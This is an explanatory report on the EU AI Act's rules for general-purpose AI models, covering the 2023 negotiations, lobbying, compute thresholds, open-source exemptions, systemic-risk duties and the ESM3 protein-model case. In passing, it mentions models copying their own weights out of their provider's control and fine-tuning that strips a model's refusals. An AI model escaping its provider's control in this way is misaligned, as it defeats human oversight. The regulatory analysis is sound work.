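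TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that the non-paper from France, Germany and Italy explicitly rejected two tiers and asked for a "balanced and innovation-friendly" law. Developers who ignored the codes would face no penalty at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that sanctions could follow only after systematic breaches and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong. Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without a sanction or an outside check. The three governments' underlying claim that the law should regulate uses and not models is a separate matter, and it has persisted since the non-paper.

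The Parliament could not easily accept this. One of its officials, speaking anonymously to Euractiv, called the document "a declaration of war". Axel Voss, a German member, said publicly that the Parliament could not accept it.

### Who lobbied, and for what

Two European start-ups had publicly argued for much the same position. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, told TIME that any regulation "should target applications, not infrastructure". Jonas Andrulis, founder of Germany's Aleph Alpha, said in October that Europe should regulate use cases but not the foundational technology. Both companies built foundation models and feared that heavy rules would hold them back against richer American and Chinese rivals.

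Both companies also had good access to their governments. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital economy minister, advised Mistral and owned part of it. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would regulate foundation models too heavily, and in October he said the Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mensch also sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. In Germany, the economy minister Robert Habeck shared a panel with Andrulis and joined the press conference at which Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding. The company also spoke at official hearings, where it says it advised on the technology.

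Taylor Wessing and Bareis both write that the three governments changed course under pressure from these companies. The evidence is circumstantial. The non-paper came close to what Mistral and Aleph Alpha had asked for, but the governments also had their own reasons. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and Germany had promised to almost double its public funding for AI research. The French representation in Brussels told TIME that France had defended "proportionate and balanced regulation" from the beginning.

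The strongest reason to think France's position had changed is that its presidency of the EU Council drafted binding duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, before Mistral existed. But a presidency drafts on behalf of all the member governments, so the text may never have reflected what France itself wanted.

Large American companies and their trade groups also lobbied to weaken the Act throughout its drafting, TIME reported. Bareis cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which put the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at more than €97 million a year. That figure dates from 2021 and covers lobbying on all EU laws, so it is weak evidence of spending on the AI Act. On 27 November, six industry organisations, including BSA, wrote to the negotiators about unclear definitions. They asked for co-regulation and opposed extra requirements on the use of copyrighted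 training data, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Stability AI, which makes image generators, asked in *Grassroots innovation in open models* for the rules to cover only models above a certain level of capability and versatility.

Smaller companies had mixed interests because many built on other firms' models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements for foundation models. In a statement of 30 November, the German AI Association (2023) agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications, and it opposed tiers based on computing power. But it also asked for a defined list of minimum duties that model developers would owe to companies building on their models. It warned that without good documentation, those companies would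 face legal risks they could not manage, and that only the richest model developers could afford to protect their customers against lawsuits.

Campaigners on the other side wanted binding rules. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said an exemption went against the values the Act was meant to protect. Amnesty International asked France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying the negotiations. Bareis argued that their plan would move the costs of compliance and liability from a few large developers to thousands of public agencies and small businesses.

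Stanford CRFM came closest to a draft that negotiators could use. On 1 December it proposed transparency duties for all foundation models, such as publishing data sources and test results. It argued that most of these duties would cost developers little because developers already had the information, but it left out legal costs and acknowledged that its estimates were informal. Developers of models with a large impact on society would have stricter duties, including outside audits. The researchers wanted to measure that impact by, for instance, the number of users or of applications built on a model, and to let the AI Office set the threshold.

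In a third campaign, earlier in 2023, Open Future, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others had asked the rapporteurs to delete a clause that denied the open-source exemption to general-purpose models. The groups accepted rules for commercial and high-risk uses, but argued that open models let outsiders examine AI without relying on the companies that make it.

### The Commission's compromise and the December deal

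On 19 November, the same weekend as the non-paper, the Commission presented a compromise that kept two tiers but greatly reduced the obligations in both. All providers of "general-purpose AI models", which replaced the term "foundation models", would have to document how their models worked. Providers of models that posed a "systemic risk", initially judged by computing power, would face extra monitoring. Providers would show compliance through codes of practice. Taylor Wessing notes that the text did not mention sanctions.

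The institutions discussed it on 21 November without agreeing. By 27 November the Parliament's negotiators had accepted the idea of a code, but only alongside binding duties. They wanted every provider to pass technical information to the companies building on its model, and they wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

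The draft attached to the presidency's note of 28 November included some binding duties, though the note described them as "very limited". A draft dated 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), shows how the text changed over the following week, as the final trilogue opened.

The first draft would have presumed that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities and so posed systemic risk. The second lowered the threshold to 10^25. The first draft also had a test of market reach, which a model met automatically once 10,000 business users in the EU had access to it. The second dropped this automatic trigger. According to a Euractiv report quoted by Open Future, the number of business users remained only as one of the criteria the AI Office could consider when designating a model itself.

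The first draft had required every provider to evaluate its models, but this duty now applied only to models with systemic risk. Providers of those models also had to carry out adversarial testing and report energy use, which partly met the Parliament's requests of 27 November. A recital listed the dangers of such models, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. None of these dangers depends on a use listed in Annex III, so the drafters were now regulating some risks that the tiers did not cover.

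The second draft also exempted open-source models from most duties if their providers published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and information on its architecture and use. Providers still had to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and the exemption did not cover the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

An article in the November draft covered general-purpose systems that deployers could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. It required their providers to name the uses they allowed and meet adapted high-risk requirements. A footnote added that a provider wishing to exclude high-risk uses would need technical measures to prevent them, such as refusing certain prompts. The article was what remained of the Council's 2022 approach. The 6 December draft omits it and the Act has no direct equivalent, which is largely why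 it remained so uncertain how the risk tiers apply to a general chat assistant.

The negotiators settled the model rules in the first part of the final trilogue and agreed on the whole Act during the night of 8 to 9 December.

### What each side gave up

The Parliament gave up its demand for substantial duties on all foundation models. Most providers now have to do little more than document their models, inform the companies that build on them, follow copyright law and summarise their training data. The Parliament also accepted an exemption for open-source models, which its own text had ruled out, and lost its requirement to register every model in a public database. In return, it got binding duties in the law itself, with a threshold set by legislators rather than the Commission.

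The three governments gave up their main demand, that developers should regulate themselves with no sanctions at first. They did get a law that gives codes of practice a large role, but as a way for providers to show they have met their legal duties rather than as a replacement for those duties, as the non-paper had proposed. They also avoided the mandatory outside red-teaming and regular independent audits in the October plan. The Act also leaves out the plan's duties for widely used general-purpose systems, although the Commission's compromise did not include them either.

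The November draft let the Commission change the threshold through implementing acts, which the Council presidency preferred because they involve the governments more. The Council as a whole conceded this point in the December draft, which switched to delegated acts, which the Parliament can block.

It is hard to say how much the lobbying affected the outcome. Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted no rules for models and did not get that. The final duties are lighter than the October ones, but all three institutions had been looking for a compromise since then, so some softening was likely even without a campaign. The open-source groups have a better claim to success because the final exemption is close to what they demanded, but the Council had already asked governments in its November note whether they could accept such an exemption.

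### The votes of 2024

France kept objecting after the deal that the duty to publish a summary of training data was too broad and the 10^25 threshold too low. It backed down before the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February 2024. The Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May, again unanimously.

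The table compares the treatment of general-purpose AI in the 2021 proposal, the three negotiating positions and the Act itself.

| Text | Who is bound | Duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nobody, for a general-purpose model as such | None; the tiers apply to systems with a regulated purpose | None for models |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Providers of general-purpose systems that may be used as high-risk systems or parts of them | High-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would set later | National fines, as for the rest of the bill |
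| Parliament position, June 2023 | Providers of all foundation models, including open-source ones | Reduce foreseeable risks; govern training data; document, test and register the model; limit energy use; guard against unlawful output | National fines, as for the rest of the bill |
| French, German and Italian non-paper, November 2023 | Developers of foundation models, through codes of conduct | Publish data sheets on the model, its tests and its intended uses | None at first; possible after systematic breaches |
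| Final Act, 2024 | Providers of general-purpose models, with lighter duties for open-source ones and extra duties for those with systemic risk | All: documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Fines from the Commission, since 2 August 2026 |

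## What counts as a general-purpose model and what its provider must do

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated by other companies into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. It includes self-supervision, a training method in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word in a text, as an example, so a model trained another way can still qualify.

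The third feature excludes very little, since even a simple speech recogniser can go into a phone, a car or a hospital's dictation software. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends mostly on the first two, and the Act leaves both vague. Recital 98 gives a rule of thumb: a model with at least a billion parameters counts as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model limited to one of these types of data can qualify if that type is flexible, and that a model its developer has tuned for a specific task can still be general-purpose.

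### The 10^23 criterion

Companies needed something easier to check, and two weeks before the duties began the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission thought it impossible to list every ability that a general-purpose model should have, so it chose an "indicative criterion": a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

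The Commission used compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. For some large language models, the guidelines give the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens comes to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold of 10^23. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although it has six times as many parameters and would arguably meet the rule of thumb in Recital 98.

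A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

The Commission's first draft, in April 2025, had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and treated it as a presumption, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that some small models behind the lower threshold were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be.

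A model's types of output matter as much as the compute used to train it. The Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of data gives it such a wide range of abilities. It also included models that generate images or video, despite their narrower uses, because a model that can draw whatever a user describes is still flexible.

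The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because it performs a single task. The guidelines treat models for music, speech synthesis and sound effects the same way. Models for chess or weather forecasting fail the criterion regardless of training compute, and they are also too narrow to be general-purpose. A model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it is general and competent at many tasks, though the guidelines give no example.

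### Duties for every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it has stood since the Digital Omnibus, sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Each provider must:

- write technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
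- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

Annexes XI and XII of the Act, which AGORA reproduces, set the minimum contents of the two sets of documents. The file for the authorities covers the model's design choices, data, compute and energy use. The file for other companies covers mostly practical matters, such as the licence, the input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. It need not include test results or compute, and the provider may protect its trade secrets.

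The copyright duty is based on an earlier directive, which lets people copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. The provider's copyright policy must explain how it finds and respects these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. The public summary follows a template that the Commission released on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, as Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* noted. More than 30 companies had not published a detailed summary by late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

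A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. None of these duties requires a provider to make its model safer. The provider has to record the tests it ran, but Article 53 does not specify which tests to run or what to do about a bad result.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) adds four duties for the most advanced models, chiefly those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that could come from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

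These duties differ from those for high-risk systems mainly because they do not depend on an intended purpose. The Lyon firm has to manage the risks of using its screener for recruitment, while a provider under Article 55 has to consider what its model could do, whoever uses it.

The Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, as one that causes a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission applies the same list to models, and counts incidents to which the model contributed only indirectly. It adds serious security breaches, even if they have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the provider's control.

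Both articles apply over a model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission takes to begin with the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning or compressing it, belongs to the same lifecycle. The provider must therefore continue its risk assessment after launch, but it does not have to start again with every update as though it had built a new model.

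### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Many companies fine-tune another firm's model, which means training it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when this makes them providers of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again use compute as the indicator, and the modification must take more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

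Very few companies do this much training. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so under the formula above the company would need about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. If the Californian developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the Lyon firm would have to add 5 trillion. Ten million old job applications of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion, or one five-hundredth of that. The Commission concedes that few modifications may qualify today and calls the rule forward-looking.

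A modifier that changes a model enough to become a provider has Article 53 duties only for its changes, so it must document the modification and summarise the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet Article 55.

The rule has an awkward fallback for companies that neither know the original model's training compute nor can estimate it. For them, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold. A customer that knows this becomes a provider if it uses about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model, while a customer that neither knows nor can estimate the figure becomes one at about 3.3 × 10^22, a fiftieth as much. The developer must include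 the figure in its documentation for the authorities but not in its documentation for customers, so a customer could become a provider because the developer kept the figure secret.

Measuring compute also misses some changes that matter. Very little training can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, and the modified model may be far riskier than the original. The Commission could still treat whoever made the change as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes systemic risk. But the guidelines contain no warning of this beyond their general wording.

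### Open-source models

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the two documentation duties and do not need an EU representative. The reasoning is that people who can inspect a model already have the information the documents would contain. Publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, so these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary.

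To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider may ask for credit, require that modified versions carry the same licence, and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

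The provider also must not make money from access to the model. It loses the exemption if it collects users' personal data for anything except security, or if the model is available only through its own website and the site charges or shows paid advertisements. Optional paid extras, such as premium versions or technical support, are allowed.

The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission pointed out in its FAQ that their providers have good reason to assess the risks before release, because safeguards are easier to remove once people have a model's weights.

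### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline also covers updates to those models, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle. A provider that launched a model in June 2025 and has fine-tuned it several times since can still use the extra two years, but starting a new large pre-training run creates a new model.

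Some older models may never comply fully because their developers did not keep good records of the training data. The Commission does not expect a provider to retrain such a model, or make it "unlearn" material, if the provider cannot undo what it did, the information no longer exists, or recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must explain the gap in its copyright policy and public summary, so a copyright owner may learn only that the provider does not know whether it used her work.

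### Building a high-risk system on another company's model

The risk tiers for uses and the rules for general-purpose models apply at the same time. The Californian developer has duties for its model however customers use it, and the Lyon firm must meet the high-risk requirements for its CV screener regardless of the underlying model. Which company owes which duties depends on how the two work together.

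| Arrangement | What the Californian developer owes | What the company selling the screener owes |
|---|---|---|
| The Lyon firm uses the model unchanged, or fine-tunes it lightly | The model duties; a written agreement to help the Lyon firm | The high-risk duties |
| The Lyon firm retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | The model duties for the original; a written agreement | The high-risk duties, plus the model duties for its changes |
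| The developer sells its own recruitment tool | Both sets | Not applicable, since the developer is the seller |
| A Canadian firm gets the model in Canada and sells a screener in the EU | The model duties, because the screener brings the model onto the EU market | The high-risk duties |
| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU | Nothing | Both sets |

In the last row, the Canadian firm would have to document the training of a model it did not train. The developer can avoid the Act through a clear exclusion, and a small company that ignores or overlooks that exclusion takes on all the duties.

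Normally, the Lyon firm gets information from the developer in two ways. Article 53 entitles any company that intends to build on the model, even one making a spam filter, to the standard file. Because the screener is high-risk, the Lyon firm is also entitled to the written agreement under Article 25. The Lyon firm must then write instructions that explain the screener's accuracy and limits to the Polish supermarket chain. If the developer withholds the standard file, the Lyon firm can complain to the AI Office.

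The standard file is unlikely to be enough for a recruitment tool. It might show the Lyon firm that the developer trained on web pages in 40 languages, but not whether the model ranks applicants with Polish surnames lower than others. The firm can test that itself by running CVs through the finished screener, but other questions are harder to answer from outside. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that providers of high-risk systems must report accuracy for specific people as well as whole datasets. They suggest training several equally accurate models and counting how often these disagree about the same person. A firm building on someone else's large model cannot retrain it several times, so if the courts adopted this reading, the Lyon firm would depend on the developer for the results.

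The companies may also disagree about where to fix a problem. Sun and colleagues discuss the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT over personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures for users, although the data may have stayed in the model. A company that finds a similar fault in a model it has bought can add a filter or rewrite the model's instructions, but only the developer can change the training.

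The Omnibus has improved the timing by delaying the high-risk duties for recruitment tools until 2 December 2027, four months after the last deadline for models. Under the original dates, the Lyon firm would have had to meet those duties from August 2026, a year before the developer of an older model had to provide any documentation.

The developer of an open-source model does not have to provide the standard documentation. Read literally, though, Article 25 still requires a written agreement between the developer and anyone who downloads the weights and builds a high-risk system, which is hard to imagine in practice.

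### ESM3, a model for designing proteins

ESM3 is a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that work with proteins instead of human language. The models handle a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies part of this information, such as a partial sequence, and the model fills in the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

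Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) that the Act should cover ESM3 but probably does not. Using a standard account that divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, they judged that ESM3 could make four steps easier: design, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Recital 110 lists lower barriers to biological weapons as a systemic risk, so legislators had this danger in mind.

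A model can have systemic risk in the legal sense only if it is general-purpose. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks, including generating sequences, predicting shapes and labelling functions, but all of them concern proteins. Qureshi and colleagues think the Act itself is unclear on whether generality within one field is enough. Recital 98 supports counting ESM3 as general-purpose, since even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters. Recital 99 supports the opposite reading, since its examples of generated content are text, audio, images and video. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the guidelines exclude ESM3 because it generates no human language and closely resembles the weather and "physical systems" models among the excluded examples.

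One of Qureshi and colleagues' figures appears to be wrong. They say that training the smallest ESM3 model took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's threshold, on 771 billion tokens. The Commission's formula, if it applies to protein models, gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of that size, a fifteenth of the threshold, unless the developer repeated the data many times. It gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, so the published figure probably belongs to that one. The smallest version, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, may therefore fail both parts of the criterion.

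The best defence of the guidelines is that they do not exclude ESM3. A model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if it is exceptionally general and capable, and Qureshi and colleagues do not address this clause. The Commission could rely on it without amending the guidelines. But the provider makes the first assessment, and a company whose model generates no language has little reason to look for an exception that would give it more duties.

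The Commission can also argue that it followed the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose", since a tool for proteins is specialised even if biologists use it in many ways. If the Commission dropped the language condition, developers of large weather models might have to write copyright policies, which would not reduce the risk of a pandemic. Qureshi and colleagues suggest a test for generality within a specialised field, but many scientific models would pass it and most are harmless. They also point out that Annex XIII, which guides the Commission in designating models with systemic risk, lists biological sequences among the types of data to consider. Legislators therefore thought about biology, though they may have meant general models that can also read genetic data.

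The evidence of danger is also disputed. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and acknowledge that their account simplifies obstacles such as obtaining materials and a laboratory. They cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that current biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk. But weak evidence is a reason to ask a developer to investigate, and Article 55 would require the developer to do so if it applied.

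The defence of the guidelines is therefore fairly strong, while the defence of the Act is weaker. How much harm a model can cause is a separate matter from how many tasks it can do, but the Act considers potential harm only for models that can do enough tasks to count as general-purpose. The use tiers do not obviously cover harmful models that can do fewer tasks.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission use a broader reading of the definition to designate ESM3 now, and then revise the guidelines, which it can do alone. Classing ESM3 as general-purpose without also designating it as a systemic risk would achieve little, since Article 53 does not address biological misuse. Amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose would be more thorough, but that needs the full legislative procedure. Any of these approaches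 would also have to deal with Article 2(6), which exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. EvolutionaryScale offers some versions of ESM3 under commercial licences, so it would struggle to claim that exemption for the whole family, but a university that released a similar model might succeed.

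## Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The duties in Article 55 of the Act apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Two definitions in Article 3 determine which models qualify.

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission expects this level to change as models improve. A model that was among the best in 2023 may therefore no longer have high-impact capabilities in 2026, even though its abilities are the same.

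Under Article 3(65), a risk counts as "systemic" only if it is specific to these high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model.

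### The same term in finance and platform law

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where EU law defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point to the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others. Economists therefore study the links between banks as well as the banks themselves, and a bank doesn't have to be unusually sophisticated to start a collapse.

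The AI Act's definition of systemic risk starts from the capabilities of a single model. If thousands of hospitals relied on the same mediocre model and it gave them all the same wrong advice, a financial regulator would recognise that as a systemic risk. Under Article 3(65) it might not be one, because an ordinary model caused it.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does not define systemic risk but lists four groups of it: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to minors, public health and well-being. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce these risks, however simple their technology. The Digital Services Act mostly addresses how content spreads among users, whereas the AI Act addresses how a model's faults pass into the products that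 companies build on it.

One service can fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, for instance when a very large search engine answers questions with a language model. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the company is presumed to have met its AI Act duties if it follows the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this works only if the company assesses the search engine and the model together, since a search engine can show a model's errors to millions of people.

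### Must a model meet both definitions?

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of two conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues concede that this wording seems to make such capabilities sufficient on their own. But they argue that a model must also pose a risk that meets all the parts of Article 3(65). Otherwise, a very capable model would get the label even if it posed no systemic risk, for example because its safeguards were nearly perfect.

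The European Commission reads the article more literally. A model has systemic-risk status from the moment it meets either condition, and its provider can then try to show that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The Commission also rejects safeguards as a reason for an exception, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce those risks.

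Both sides accept that a model could have high-impact capabilities without posing systemic risk. They disagree about who has to show this and what evidence counts. The Act's text favours the Commission on the first question. It lets providers show "exceptionally" that a model poses no systemic risk, which would be odd if someone first had to show that it does. The Commission's position on safeguards also makes practical sense, because a provider that was exempt from Article 55 due to its safeguards would no longer have a duty under that article to maintain them.

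The word "specific" in Article 3(65) probably matters more, because it limits which harms providers must consider. Hacker and colleagues examine three ways to read it:

- The category of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Since writing text is such an ability, false statements and large-scale discrimination could both count.
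- The level of risk, meaning its likelihood combined with its severity, must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open rule but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk fits the Act best. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities, and a compute threshold would make little sense for abilities that nearly every model has. On this reading, even a severe risk is not systemic if it is equally high in old and new models. Their examples of harm from older technology include sexual deepfakes made with image models well behind the frontier. Legislators eventually addressed these deepfakes by banning a use of AI in the Digital Omnibus.

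Hacker and colleagues also object to the requirement of an impact on the EU market. If "market" means only commerce, a model that discriminated against a minority might not qualify as a systemic risk until the effect showed up in economic figures. They prefer a broader reading that treats fundamental rights as part of the market. The definition does mention those rights, but as a cause of market impact, so a provider could argue for the narrower meaning.

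### From a training plan to a classification

The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026) places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model.

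Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the notification procedure. If the Californian developer from the earlier example plans a new model, under the guidelines it should estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, it must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The two weeks start when the developer knows the model will pass the threshold, so the Commission can learn of a model months before it exists. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep checking during training and afterwards.

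The developer can dispute the classification in its notification. It must supply evidence of what the model can do or will be able to do, including actual or forecast benchmark results (scores on standard tests). The European Commission also advises the developer to describe the model's size, data and training techniques, the tools the model will use and how much text it can take in at once. To succeed, the developer's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the developer.

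The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

A provider that fails to give a required notification can be fined, and the Commission can designate its model anyway. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, not the day of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported around the end of July 2026 that this panel had 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting.

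For these designations, the Commission has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy;
- the types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other tests, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
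- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The figure of 10,000 registered business users comes from the November 2023 draft, in which reaching it would have put a model in the systemic-risk tier automatically. It now supports only one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion.

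Six months after designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but only for new reasons. The article gives no such right to a provider whose model entered the tier through the compute threshold, and that provider can object only "with its notification". If a model was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission, the provider therefore has no clear way to have it removed from the tier once newer models overtake it.

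The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It must change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. It can also amend the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act.

The threshold has not changed, including under the Omnibus. It is less certain whether the European Commission has designated a model or accepted a rebuttal, which it has been able to do since August 2025. In an FAQ on the start of its enforcement powers in August 2026, the Commission described information received from providers and "technical compliance dialogues" with them over the previous year, but it mentioned neither a designation nor an accepted rebuttal. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models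 but not its reasoning in individual cases.

### The arithmetic

The Commission's formula for a language model's training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. It uses 6 because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
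| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion tokens.

The formula covers only training on those tokens, but the threshold applies to all compute that builds the model's capabilities before release. The European Commission asks providers to count this compute, with some exceptions.

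| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
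| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Tests, red-teaming, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

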